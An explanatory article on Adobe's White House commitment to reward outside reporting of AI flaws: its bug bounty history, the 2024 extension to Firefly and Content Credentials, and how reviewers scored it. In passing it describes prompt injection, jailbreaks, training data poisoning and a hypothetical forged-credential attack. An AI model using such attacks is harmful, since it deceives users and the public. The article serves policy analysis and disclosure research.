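# How Adobe kept its White House commitment on third-party reporting of AI vulnerabilities

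## What Adobe promised in September 2023

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises on safety, security and public trust that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them first, in July. On September 12 the White House announced that eight more companies had joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

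Adobe, the maker of Photoshop and Illustrator, was new to selling generative AI. Adobe (2023) released Firefly, its family of generative AI models, for commercial use on September 13, the day after the signing, following a six-month beta. Firefly first generated images and later also video. Adobe also had a stake in labeling AI content through its Content Credentials, signed metadata that record how someone made and edited a piece of content. They are built on the open C2PA standard. Firefly attaches them to its output by default, and Adobe likens them to a nutrition label. A year later, Adobe (2024) combined the metadata with fingerprinting and invisible watermarking so that a viewer could recover the record even from a screenshot.

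Adobe signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). In it, companies promise to red-team their models (organize people to try to make them fail), share information about risks with governments and each other, guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study AI's possible harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. The fourth commitment, on reporting flaws, is two sentences long.

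### Two kinds of flaw

An outsider who reports a flaw in an AI product may have found a security vulnerability or unsafe model behavior. A security vulnerability lets someone break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. For example, a bug in the Firefly website could let one customer open another customer's files. Unsafe model behavior is harmful, biased or otherwise unwanted output, and it can occur without a security breach. An image model could draw every surgeon as a man, for example, while its servers worked as intended.

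Wording a request to get past a model's safeguards is something like an attack, but it produces a harmful image rather than a stolen file. Whether a report of it counts as a vulnerability depends on the rules of the program that receives it.

Software companies usually receive outside reports of flaws in one of two ways. A bug bounty pays for valid reports, and it can be public, open to anyone, or private, open only to researchers the company has accepted. A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) takes reports but does not pay for them. Both began as ways to report security vulnerabilities, and a company that runs one does not necessarily want people to use it to report biased images.

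### The reporting commitment, clause by clause

In the heading of the commitment, Adobe promised to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Merely tolerating reports would not meet this commitment, because "incent" means to encourage them. The pairing of "issues" with "vulnerabilities" suggests that the drafters had more than security bugs in mind.

The first sentence of the commitment gives the reason for it, which is that AI systems may still have weaknesses after robust red-teaming. The second gives companies two ways to meet the obligation. A company can set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for "systems within scope" to reward the responsible disclosure of weaknesses, "such as unsafe behaviors", or it can agree "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Responsible disclosure means telling the company first, so that it can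 fix the problem before others learn of it.

If Adobe had chosen to create a new program, it would have needed a bounty, contest or prize for Firefly, which would most naturally have rewarded researchers for showing that the model behaved unsafely. Adobe would then have had to decide which images count as unsafe, how bad each kind is, and what a report of one is worth, and security teams have little practice making those decisions.

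Using the existing program takes much less work. Adobe would add Firefly to the list of products that researchers in its bounty may test, and could leave the other rules unchanged, including any rule that limits payment to security vulnerabilities. Adobe took this route in May 2024, when it extended its bounty to Firefly and Content Credentials (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

Grammatically, the phrase about unsafe behaviors applies only to new bounties, since nothing after the "or" repeats it for existing programs. The White House also listed the commitment under "Security", next to the protection of model weights, which supports the same reading. A company that read the sentence strictly could add its AI products to an ordinary security bounty and consider the commitment met.

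The commitment's purpose weighs against the narrow reading. Outside reporting is meant to catch what red-teaming misses, and the first commitment requires red-teaming to cover "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". A bounty that rejects reports of biased output therefore excludes some of what outside reporting is meant to catch. It would also be a little odd for the drafters to offer two ways of doing the same thing but care about unsafe behavior in only one. Still, because the commitment says "or", the narrow reading is easier to defend from the wording alone. The ambiguity later affected Adobe's marks because academic reviewers scored the two routes as separate tests.

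Under either route, the text sets no minimum reward and does not require a bounty to be public, so a private one qualifies. It also sets no deadline for answering reports and does not require companies to publish anything about them. A VDP alone would not satisfy either route, because it offers no reward.

The fact sheet that the White House issued on the day of the signing is looser. It commits companies to "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting" of vulnerabilities in their AI products, on the grounds that a robust reporting mechanism helps them find and fix problems quickly. It does not mention bounties, contests or prizes, so a company with a working VDP that accepted reports about its AI products could claim to have met the commitment as worded there. The fact sheet is also arguably narrower about what outsiders may report, because it omits the phrase "unsafe behaviors", although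 its explanation refers to "issues" that persist after release. The full text is the stricter standard for judging Adobe, and the better one, because it is the list of commitments itself and the fact sheet only summarizes it.

### Which Firefly models fall within scope

The meaning of "systems within scope" depends on a clause near the top of the document, which limits any promise about particular models to generative models that are "overall more powerful" than a benchmark. That benchmark changed between the two rounds of signing.

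The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the July version, set the benchmark at the industry frontier. A model had to be more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. The September version changed the benchmark to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. The wording of the reporting commitment did not change.

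Under the July clause, Adobe could have argued that each new Firefly model was exempt because it had not overtaken the best image generators on the market. The September clause removes that argument by comparing Adobe's models only with its own earlier ones, so any clear improvement on those is in scope.

On September 12, 2023, Adobe's most advanced generative model was, as far as its announcements show, the first Firefly image model. That model was the benchmark that new models had to exceed. The commercial launch the next day appears to have used the same model. Adobe's headline that day promised "new" models, but when Adobe (2023) announced the next generation on October 10, it counted more than three billion images from Firefly's "initial model" since the beta began in March. Read strictly, the new-program route therefore excluded the image model that Adobe put on sale the day after it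 signed.

The exemption mattered for four weeks, until Firefly Image 2 came out on October 10. Adobe said the new model produced higher-quality images, rendered skin, hair and hands better, and understood prompts more fully. Adobe could hardly make those claims and deny that the model was more powerful than the one before. It introduced two other models the same day, the Firefly Vector Model for editable graphics and the Firefly Design Model for templates. Whether the exemption covered them is less clear. Each does a narrower job than an image model, and the clause gives no method for deciding whether a good template generator is "overall" more powerful than a good picture generator.

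Firefly Image 3 followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as Adobe's flagship model at the end of that year, and on any sensible reading the commitment covers it.

The word "current" in the clause is ambiguous. It could refer to the company's best model at the time of signing, so that every later model is compared with the first Firefly model. It could also refer to the company's best model at the time of each new release. Image 2 and Image 3 qualify under either reading. A later model that was smaller or more specialized might qualify only under the first.

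These questions of scope may matter little for a company that uses an existing bounty program, because "within scope" appears only in the half of the sentence about new bounties. Such a company promises to include "AI systems", with no qualifier. Taken literally, that covers the first Firefly model too, and perhaps older AI features in Adobe's products. The easier route may therefore cover more products while requiring less for each. Content Credentials are records attached to content, not a generative model, and they belong with the fifth commitment, on recognizing AI-generated material. Adobe could have left them out of its bounty without breaking the fourth commitment.

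### Legal force

The commitments are not legally binding, as Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* (2023) noted on the day of the signing, and the government does not enforce them, according to Deccan Herald's *White House says 8 more companies have pledged to make AI safe*. When the July group signed, O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The September text left this open too. Wang and colleagues consider the lack of any mechanism to monitor what the companies did or inform the public about it a design flaw.

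The commitments also set no deadline for having a bounty, although according to the fact sheet the companies chose to undertake them "immediately". Adobe took about seven and a half months to extend its own bounty, which is slow for an immediate commitment but doesn't violate any written term.

The September text also gives companies some latitude that the July text lacks. A new passage in the introduction recognizes that AI companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles, and that how they manage risk under each commitment depends on what each AI system can do. Adobe could fairly cite this passage to explain why a bounty for an image generator need not look like one for a chatbot, but citing it as a reason for having no bounty would be a stretch.

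The companies "intend" to keep following the commitments until government rules on largely the same subjects take over. The text does not specify which rules would count. The Biden administration presented the arrangement as temporary, a first step toward binding obligations, and was preparing an executive order on AI at the time. President Biden signed that order in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The commitments predated the order and did not depend on it, and as Wang and colleagues observe, the rescission left them in place.

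### What Adobe said when it signed

Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel and chief trust officer, spoke to Axios for the company, mostly about subjects other than vulnerability reporting. Rao said Adobe had worked on responsible AI for four years, citing its leadership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition that promotes ways of showing when someone has used AI to make or edit content. Rao welcomed the White House's involvement for the momentum it would bring to "these initiatives".

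Rao's blog post of the same day, Adobe's *The FAIR Act* (2023), promoted a proposed federal law that would let artists sue people who use AI to imitate them for commercial gain. Meyer (2023), in *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*, remarked that such a law would suit Adobe and its peers because artists would sue the impersonator rather than the company that sold the tool. Rao treated the White House commitments mainly as incomplete because, according to The Fashion Law, Rao found that they did not protect creators' styles.

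A week later, Rao (2023) wrote *Why AI?*, a short piece for a software trade association. It called the commitments "a strong foundation" for responsible AI development, then discussed Firefly's training data and the FAIR Act. It did not mention bounties or outsiders reporting flaws of any kind, and neither did the remarks to Axios.

Another 2023 post by Rao is titled "Building safe, secure, and trustworthy AI: Adobe's commitments to our customers and community". Wang and colleagues, who reviewed Adobe's public documents promise by promise, cite it as evidence of the company's work on provenance (the origin and history of content). For the bug bounty, they cite a 2024 Adobe post.

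It would be unfair to read much bad faith into this, since Rao, the general counsel, also passed over most of the other commitments and had a bill to promote. But Adobe continued to link its signature to provenance. In a March 2024 case study for Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework*, the company listed the White House commitments among its responses to the difficulty of telling fact from fiction in AI-generated content, then described its work on Firefly and Content Credentials to disclose the use of AI.

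## Opening the bug bounty to Firefly and Content Credentials in 2024

Adobe had accepted outsiders' reports of security flaws for more than eight years when it signed the commitments. It paid for only some of them, and its pages were inconsistent about which ones.

### What Adobe paid for before 2024

On March 4, 2015, Adobe opened a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) for its websites and online services on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive and sort reports from outside researchers. Lemos (2015), in *Adobe Creates Web Flaw Reporting Program, Sans Bounty*, reported that researchers could earn a better reputation score on HackerOne but no money. A spokesperson told Lemos that Adobe preferred to invest in its own testing and in consultants, who could have access to internal engineers and materials. HackerOne's Katie Moussouris said that many companies set up a process for receiving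 reports before they start paying for them. Adobe later began paying for reports on some of its products.

Adobe acquired a paid public bug bounty in 2018 when it bought the e-commerce platform Magento, now Adobe Commerce. Magento paid $100 to $10,000 per flaw. On September 10, it announced that it would fold its bounty into Adobe's unpaid program. ChannelX's *Magento won't ditch 'bug bounty' scheme after all* (2018) describes an uproar among users. A Magento product manager confirmed on September 11 that payments would end, and a colleague announced the next day that they would continue, according to Hypernode (2018), a hosting company that opposed the cut. Magento moved the bounty to HackerOne on January 28, 2019 (Magento, 2019).

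After that, Adobe's public program accepted reports on nearly everything the company made but paid only for flaws in Commerce and Magento. FireBounty's *Adobe* (2015) reproduces the policy, though the text must date from after 2015 because it covers Magento. The policy offered $5,000 to $10,000 for a critical flaw in the core Commerce software and $100 to $200 for a minor one. It also accepted unpaid reports about any address ending in adobe.com, which would include the Firefly website. If that rule was in force in 2023, a researcher could have reported a flaw in the site but would not have been paid.

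Adobe also ran a private bounty called Adobe-VIP, which paid for flaws in other products. In *Attention Security Researchers* (2023), Daniel Ventura, who manages the Adobe team that handles reported flaws, invited any qualified researcher on HackerOne to apply. By then the private bounty covered all of Adobe's desktop and mobile apps, and Adobe had doubled its maximum rewards. Arghire noted in *Adobe Inviting Researchers to Private Bug Bounty Program* that the public program still covered only Commerce and Magento, presumably meaning the part that paid.

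Adobe announced a Hall of Fame for researchers on August 23, 2023, three weeks before the signing, according to its *Security Researchers*. Some coverage of the 2024 expansion presented the Hall of Fame as new. According to Adobe's *Security Researcher Hall of Fame*, a valid report earns from one point for a low-severity flaw to ten for a critical one. The top scorers choose a prize, such as a fleece jacket or a year of Adobe's software. The Hall of Fame follows the bounty's usual scope and exclusions, so it did not widen what researchers could report.

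Outsiders were testing Firefly for money before it joined any standing bounty. In the fall of 2023, Adobe took part in the last round of the Ambassador World Cup, a HackerOne contest in which national teams look for flaws in companies' products. Ventura, in *Adobe Recap*, listed Firefly among six Adobe products in the contest and reported that more than 80 hackers had found over 200 vulnerabilities. Members of several teams praised how fast Adobe paid. According to HackerOne's *Kicking Off the Final Round of the 2023 Ambassador World Cup* (2023), the final was due on October 19, about five weeks after Adobe signed its White House commitment.

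The White House text allows "contests" as well as bounties, so Adobe could cite this one as early compliance, but the case would be weak. The contest lasted eight months, began well before the signing, and limited its last round to hackers who had advanced through the earlier ones. Ventura did not break down the 200 vulnerabilities by product, so possibly none of them concerned Firefly. Still, the event shows that Adobe was willing to pay for Firefly flaws months before it announced a lasting offer.

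### The expansion of May and July 2024

Adobe made that offer on May 1, 2024, when it extended its bug bounty to Firefly and to its implementation of Content Credentials. MediaNews4U's *Adobe collaborates with ethical hackers to build safer, more secure AI tools* (2024) reproduces the announcement. According to Crouse's *Adobe Adds Firefly and Content Credentials to Bug Bounty Program* (2024), members of the private bounty could start that day, but the public would have to wait until the second half of the year. Crouse reported rewards of $100 to $10,000, depending on the type and severity of the flaw.

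SmartPlanet's *Adobe wants your help finding security flaws in Content Credentials and Firefly* pointed out that the HackerOne page listed rewards of $100 to $10,000, while a page on Adobe's own website that week ruled out "monetary rewards for bug submissions". SmartPlanet wondered whether that sentence referred only to the private program.

An older version of Adobe's page described both its private program and its public vulnerability disclosure program (VDP). It said the private program offered rewards, but a later sentence ruled out payment without saying which program it meant. The same sentence appears in Adobe's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Policy*, which covers only the public VDP. Even there it was not quite accurate, since Adobe was paying for reports of Commerce flaws. The older page added to the confusion by calling the unpaid VDP "our public bug bounty program".

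Adobe's announcement gave no amounts, and the reported range matches the Commerce range on the public HackerOne page. Journalists may have taken the figures from that page, which would make them weak evidence of what the private bounty paid for a flaw in Firefly. Crouse also interviewed Ventura, who may have confirmed the figures. The range is the best available figure, but Adobe did not publish it as a price list for AI flaws.

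Adobe opened the bounty to the public on July 25, 2024, when Ventura, in *Adobe Transforms Public Vulnerability Disclosure Program into a Paid Bug Bounty Program*, named nine products for which anyone could earn a reward. The list included Firefly, Content Credentials, the web versions of Photoshop and Acrobat, two mobile apps, ColdFusion, Adobe Learning Manager and Magento, for which Adobe already paid bounties. Researchers no longer needed Adobe's approval to earn money for reporting a Firefly flaw. The commitment allows private bounties, so opening the program to everyone went beyond it.

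Ventura also offered an extra 10% for valid reports on Firefly and Content Credentials, through a code that expired on December 31, 2024. If the reported range applied, the bonus was worth between $10 and $1,000. That was probably too little to draw a specialist away from better-paid work, but it set the two AI-related products apart from the other seven. In November, Adobe made the same 10% offer for Photoshop Web and its login services at a Romanian security conference. Basic rewards there ran from $100 to $5,000, according to DefCamp's *Hack 4 Adobe*, so for at least some products in the public bounty, the top basic reward was half the reported maximum.

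Adobe published only totals for its bounty payments. Ventura wrote in July that the private bounty had received 317 unique reports and paid more than $200,000 in three months. That averages roughly $630 a report, or more per paid report if some earned nothing. Researchers waited an average of 18 days for a reward. The three months fall almost entirely after May 1, so the totals could include the first Firefly reports. They show that Adobe ran a working program that paid people, but they cover every product in the private bounty, so how much of the money went to AI flaws is unknown.

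### What Adobe asked researchers to find

For Firefly, Adobe referred researchers to the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Models and named three of its entries: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and training data poisoning. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes lists of common security risks that many companies use as checklists. This list covers software built on models that read and write text, so some entries fit an image generator better than others.

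Prompt injection means giving a model instructions that override those of its developer or user. In a typical case, an assistant reads a web page containing hidden instructions and forwards the user's email to a stranger. In 2024 Firefly mostly turned a user's description or picture into an image. It had no access to the user's email, and the person typing the prompt was usually the only one giving instructions. People also use the term for getting past a model's safeguards, which applies to Firefly but results in unsafe model behavior.

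Sensitive information disclosure fits better, though often for reasons that have little to do with AI. A faulty access check could expose customers' uploaded pictures, as on any website that stores files. The risk specific to the model is that it might reproduce an image from its training data. According to Computer Weekly's *Adobe expands bug bounty programme to account for GenAI*, Adobe trained Firefly on its stock library, openly licensed images and public-domain work. Reproducing a stock photo could create a legal problem for Adobe, but it would rarely reveal sensitive information.

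Training data poisoning is a real risk for image models. An attacker who slipped enough doctored pictures into the training set could teach the model a false association, such as one between a company's logo and violence. But an outsider can hardly prove such a flaw within Adobe's rules. Ventura told HackerOne that Adobe requires a proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that the attack works. Adobe also forbids researchers to do anything that could harm the company or its customers. Planting bad images in the stock library and waiting for the next Firefly model would break that rule.

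The list was a reasonable starting point for security researchers, who already knew OWASP's work. Ventura told Crouse that many of them were still catching up with generative AI. Adobe's announcement gave them no comparable guidance on how image generators can go wrong, such as by producing sexual pictures of real people or stereotyped portraits.

Adobe's request about Content Credentials was more specific. The company wanted to know about "traditional risks" and deliberate abuse of the tool, especially by "incorrectly attaching them to the wrong asset". This is the main worry because of how credentials work. The software that issues a credential computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's exact contents. It puts the hash into a record of how the file was made and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the hash with the file.

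Editing the picture or the record afterwards makes that check fail, which is what Adobe means by calling the metadata "tamper-evident". Removing the record is easy, but it leaves the picture with no history rather than a false one. The serious attack is to get a valid signature on a false record. If a bug let someone upload a real news photograph of a politician taking a bribe and receive the credential that Firefly gives its own output, the photograph would carry Adobe's signed statement that AI had made it. A bug that let a forger give a synthetic picture the history of an ordinary photograph would be just as useful.

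Attackers could also target the watermarks and fingerprints that help viewers find a missing record. If someone could copy the watermark from one picture to another, a search might return the wrong record even though nobody had broken a signature. Adobe limited its offer to its own implementation, so a weakness in the C2PA standard or in another company's signing software might not earn a reward.

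### Two hypothetical reports

Suppose a researcher finds that altering a request to the Firefly website can make Adobe's server sign a credential for a picture that Firefly did not create. The researcher tests this with a personal account and submits the steps with a sample file. The published rules clearly covered such a report because Content Credentials were in scope, and Adobe had named this specific abuse in its announcement.

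The announcement matters because the general rule alone would leave some doubt about whether a flaw that allows false credentials qualifies for a reward. On its later page for the public bounty, Adobe asks for vulnerabilities that could affect "the security or privacy of our customers". But the victim of a false credential is often a newspaper reader who has never bought anything from Adobe. The size of the reward would also be hard to predict, because a severity scale made for break-ins does not measure how many people a forged record might deceive.

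Suppose another researcher finds a wording that gets past Firefly's filters and produces a gory picture of a living politician. Firefly was in scope too, and the researcher could argue that the wording is a prompt injection, which Adobe had asked researchers to report. Adobe's announcement did not define prompt injection or mention harmful images. Its general rule counts against the report, since the picture appears only in the researcher's own account and exposes no customer's data. But neither the announcement nor the older HackerOne policy lists harmful output among its exclusions.

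Adobe would probably have declined to pay. The older policy set rewards by CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of security flaws. CVSS measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a harmful picture that caused no such damage would score zero, and rewards started at 0.1. Adobe may have used another method for Firefly, but it did not publish one. SecurityWeek's *Adobe Adds Content Credentials and Firefly to Bug Bounty Program* also described the offer as being for "security defects". A report that Firefly drew every surgeon as a man would have had even less chance of a reward, because it involves no attack.

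Adobe's unclear rules also left researchers with some legal risk. Adobe promises not to sue people whose testing is consistent with its policy. Researchers can be fairly confident that this covers probing the Firefly website for access flaws, but they cannot tell from the rules whether Adobe would regard repeatedly trying to make Firefly produce gore as authorized testing or as misuse.

Adobe added its AI products to the bounty but did not change its test for a valid flaw. The sentence about customers' security and privacy is the same in the unpaid VDP policy and in the later rules that list Firefly. Adding AI products to an existing bounty is the easier of the two routes in the White House text, and on the narrow reading it is enough to meet the commitment.

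### Whether the commitment was the motive

Neither the May announcement, which SiliconANGLE attributes to Ventura, nor Ventura's July post mentions the White House or the voluntary commitments. In a statement for the May announcement, Rao, who had spoken for Adobe when it signed the commitments, talked about misinformation instead.

The announcement's opening sentence is weak evidence that anyone at Adobe had the reporting commitment in mind. It mentions Adobe's "ongoing commitment to advancing safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and the White House used the same three adjectives in its fact sheet on the signing. But the phrase was common by then, partly because the administration kept using it, and the rest of the sentence is about transparency on what language models can do.

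Adobe had reasons to act besides the White House commitment. It had been adding products to its private bounty for more than a year, and Firefly was an obvious next addition. Google had extended its bounty to generative AI in October 2023, and Microsoft and OpenAI were also paying for reports of flaws in their AI products. All three had signed the commitments too, so the pledge may have influenced the whole industry, but they also had new products to protect. The reporting commitment did not require Adobe to include Content Credentials, so its decision to do so suggests that it was thinking about its own products.

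The pledge may still have been a motive. Posts for security researchers rarely explain which promise a new reward is meant to fulfill, and Adobe's lawyers could have asked for the expansion without Ventura saying so. The public record does not show whether Adobe would have expanded the bounty without signing the pledge.

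## How outside reviewers scored Adobe

Two outside reviews scored Adobe on how it handled reports of flaws in its AI systems. Adobe did badly in the first, shortly before it opened its bounty to Firefly. The second covered the period up to the end of 2024 and gave Adobe half marks, partly because of how the reviewers treated the word "or".

### A test of reporting channels in February 2024

In February 2024, Adam Jones, writing in a personal capacity, examined how AI companies received reports of flaws. Jones read their published procedures, then sent test reports to see whether the procedures worked. Jones reviewed all 15 companies that had signed the White House commitments by then, scoring Google DeepMind separately from Google. Adobe scored 6 out of 20.

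That put Adobe level with Amazon and ahead of only IBM, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI. The median score was 12, and Google and Nvidia got full marks. According to Jones, a company could earn 17 points just by listing a contact email and responding to queries, so Adobe must have missed at least 11 of those 17. Jones found every company's press contact within minutes, and each was an ordinary email address.

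Jones looked for ways to report both cybersecurity flaws and "model vulnerabilities", a broad category that included bias, potential for misuse, prompt injection, data poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and even poor general performance. The category covers unsafe model behavior as well as some security flaws. Companies scored much better on cybersecurity than on model vulnerabilities. Adobe had accepted security reports since 2015, so it probably lost most of its points on model vulnerabilities.

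Jones's review drew partly on commitments that some of the companies had made to the British government, which wanted "clear, user-friendly, and publicly described processes" for reporting model vulnerabilities. Adobe had signed only the American commitments. Those require a reward for outsiders, and Jones's scale evidently did not, since Nvidia got 20 points without a bounty that later reviewers could find. Because of these differences, Adobe's score of 6 is poor evidence that it broke its promise to the White House, though it is better evidence that an outsider would have had trouble reporting a vulnerability.

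Jones ran the test less than three months before Adobe's May 2024 expansion. In a retest that autumn, a report of a security flaw in Firefly might have fared better, because by then Adobe listed the product in a program that paid for reports and was open to anyone. That change would probably have made less difference to a report of biased images.

### Thirty yes-or-no tests

Wang and colleagues assessed Adobe after the expansion, in a review published in October 2025. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and applied them to 16 companies. Apple, the sixteenth, signed in July 2024.

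The reviewers used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They searched by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search service. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four reviewers settled the rest together. They attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

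A zero on this scale means that the reviewers did not find enough public evidence that the company had acted. Most of the commitments do not require companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise and still score zero. This is a serious weakness in scoring subjects like model weight protection, where secrecy can be sensible. It matters less for bounties because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to tell them about the reward.

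Adobe passed 11 of the 30 indicators, or 36.7%, compared with an average of 53%. It tied with Inflection and Stability AI, and only Apple scored lower. Adobe earned four of its 11 points under the commitment on recognizing AI-generated content, through Content Credentials and related work. Several other companies got those four points by default because their main models do not produce images or audio.

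Adobe scored 50% on the reporting commitment. The average was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. The rubric has one indicator for each of the two options in the White House text. Adobe passed the indicator for adding AI systems to an existing bounty because it had expanded its program to Firefly and Content Credentials. It failed the indicator for establishing bounties, contests or prizes because, the reviewers wrote, it "has an existing bug bounty that includes AI systems" and had not set up a new one.

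To pass that second test, a company needed a bounty, contest or prize that rewarded outsiders for reporting model vulnerabilities and safety issues. The program had to cover the company's flagship model, and the company had to explain publicly how it worked and how to take part. Under the criteria, "Company-wide bounty programs do not count", which excludes a program like Adobe's no matter what it pays for.

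Adobe scored zero on the red-teaming commitment, where its bug bounty did not help either. The reviewers acknowledged that Adobe worked with outside security researchers but did not consider this an organized effort dedicated to external red-teaming. Their criteria do not count bug bounties as red-teaming. This seems right, because otherwise a company could run a bug bounty and skip red-teaming.

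In practice, the reviewers required little more than a bounty. Cohere and Stability AI passed the external red-teaming indicator by taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The reviewers did not mention Adobe's 2023 HackerOne contest when explaining their scoring, but it would probably have failed their requirement that an exercise focus solely on red-teaming.

### Counting "or" as "and"

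The White House text joins the two routes with "or", but the rubric makes each worth half the marks. A company that takes only one route and completes it gets 50%. In their appendix, the reviewers quote the second route but replace the first route and the "or" with an ellipsis.

Inflection lost half its marks for the opposite reason to Adobe. It passed the indicator on establishing a bounty because it ran a closed pilot for its AI, but it failed the one on adding AI systems to an existing bounty because it "did not have an existing bug bounty". The commitment does not require a company to add AI systems to a program it doesn't have. Google lost half its marks for the same reason as Adobe, which the reviewers gave in almost the same words.

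If either route were enough for a full score, Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta would rise from 50% to 100%. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI already had 100%, and the other eight companies would stay at zero. The average across all 16 companies would rise from 34.4% to 50%.

The correction barely changes Adobe's overall score. With the two indicators merged, Adobe passes 11 of 29, which raises its total from 36.7% to 37.9%. It would still be tied with Inflection and Stability AI.

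A score of 100% better measures whether Adobe did what the sentence requires, because the sentence offers a choice of methods and using one is enough. But the reviewers say their criteria also reflect the goals underlying the commitments, and splitting the credit between the options is easier to defend on that basis.

### The case for scoring a safety bounty separately

A bounty designed for model safety can pay for reports of the "unsafe behaviors" named in the White House text, while a security bounty that has only added an AI product to its list may reject them. If both receive full marks, the score doesn't show whether a company pays for reports of dangerous or biased output or only for reports of break-ins.

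Other work suggests that this difference matters to researchers. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that companies often explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their standard security channels. Researchers who look for harmful output can also violate a developer's usage policies, and they may not know whether the company's promise of legal protection covers them. Piao, Li and Woods studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that jailbreaks were among the problems vendors most often exclude.

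Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes "flaw bounties", a standard report form, and legal language to protect good-faith research. According to the paper, many researchers keep flaws to themselves, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. A bounty that pays only for security vulnerabilities gives someone who finds a stereotyped image no added reason to report it to the affected developers.

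Anthropic's program is the best example in the review of what a separate bounty can add. Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for model safety issues, then expanded the program to universal jailbreaks, which work against a model's safeguards across many subjects. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic both points, one for running the bounty and one for expanding it, and cited the same Anthropic post for each.

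The second point is a little generous, because Anthropic's bounty was already about AI models and it is odd to credit the company with adding AI systems to it. But the program plainly rewards the kind of report described in the White House text. It was unclear from Adobe's 2024 rules whether the company would pay for such a report, so a reviewer interested in unsafe model behavior can fairly rank Anthropic higher.

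The gap between Adobe and the other two companies with full marks is harder to justify. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with expanding its bounty to include model issues, citing a 2023 OpenAI document. That document is older than the article, so a policy change after the article cannot explain the conflict.

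Microsoft's full marks raise a similar doubt. The company passed the indicator that is supposed to require a bounty for safety issues, but according to an article in Transformer, the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta did not cover jailbreaks or getting a model to help with misuse. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety efforts for AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. If the article is right about OpenAI and Microsoft, the separate mark did not reliably identify the companies that paid for reports of unsafe behavior, and we can learn little from Adobe's lower score about how it compared with those two.

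### Whether the wording is too weak

Stein-Perlman objected mainly to the commitment itself, saying its language is so vague that a bounty that "excludes many issues with models arguably complies". The comment was about the companies that signed in July 2023, but Adobe signed the same wording in September. On this view, Adobe's recalculated 100% is accurate but not very impressive, because the promise was easy to keep.

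Transformer is not entirely consistent. It treats OpenAI's exclusion of model issues as a failure to meet the commitments, but accepts that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met them with narrow bounties. The commitment's two routes may explain part of the difference. The example of unsafe behaviors appears in the half of the sentence about new bounties, and OpenAI had started a new bounty, while Google and Meta had added AI to existing ones. Microsoft does not fit this explanation, because it had also launched a new AI bounty.

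Wang and colleagues also complain that the commitments are vague. They recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The White House could have settled Adobe's case by adding a sentence on whether an existing bounty had to accept reports of unsafe behavior.

### Why Nvidia got both 20 out of 20 and zero

The two reviews often disagree because they measured different things. The last column below shows the recalculated score, with either route sufficient.

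| Company | Jones, February 2024 | Reporting commitment, Wang and colleagues | Either route sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 6/20 | 50% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 13/20 | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 20/20 | 50% | 100% |
| Inflection | 16/20 | 50% | 100% |
| Nvidia | 20/20 | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 12/20 | 100% | 100% |
| Salesforce | 9/20 | 0% | 0% |

Jones gave Nvidia full marks and praised its contact point for model vulnerabilities as exceptionally clear and easy to use. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Nvidia had a bounty covering AI, and gave it zero. Both scores can be right if Nvidia ran a good vulnerability disclosure program but had no such bounty.

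Nvidia's score of zero follows from the wording of the commitment, though Nvidia might have passed under the looser wording of the fact sheet. In February 2024, someone who had found a model producing biased output could probably have reported it more easily to Nvidia than to Adobe, though neither company was likely to pay for the report.

Salesforce had a bounty, which it cited as a way of encouraging outsiders to find flaws. Wang and colleagues gave it neither point because it had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. Adobe got one point because it had listed Firefly among the products its bounty covered. Salesforce may have accepted reports about its AI anyway, but the reviewers were right to insist on a clear statement. Researchers need to know that a product is in scope before they test it, both to be paid and to avoid legal trouble.

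The reviewers did not require a bounty to be public. Anthropic and Inflection passed with closed programs, while Cohere failed with an invitation-only bounty because it had published too little about how the bounty worked. Adobe announced in May 2024 that its private bounty covered Firefly, and that alone would probably have earned the point. Adobe opened the program to everyone in July, which made it more useful but did not raise the score.

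A yes-or-no test also doesn't measure how well a bounty works. Adobe would have received the same mark whether it paid $100 or $100,000 for a serious flaw, and whether it replied in a day or a year. Jones did check for replies, but that was before Firefly joined the bounty. Neither review established how many flaws outsiders had reported in Firefly or how many Adobe had fixed.

### No public account from Adobe

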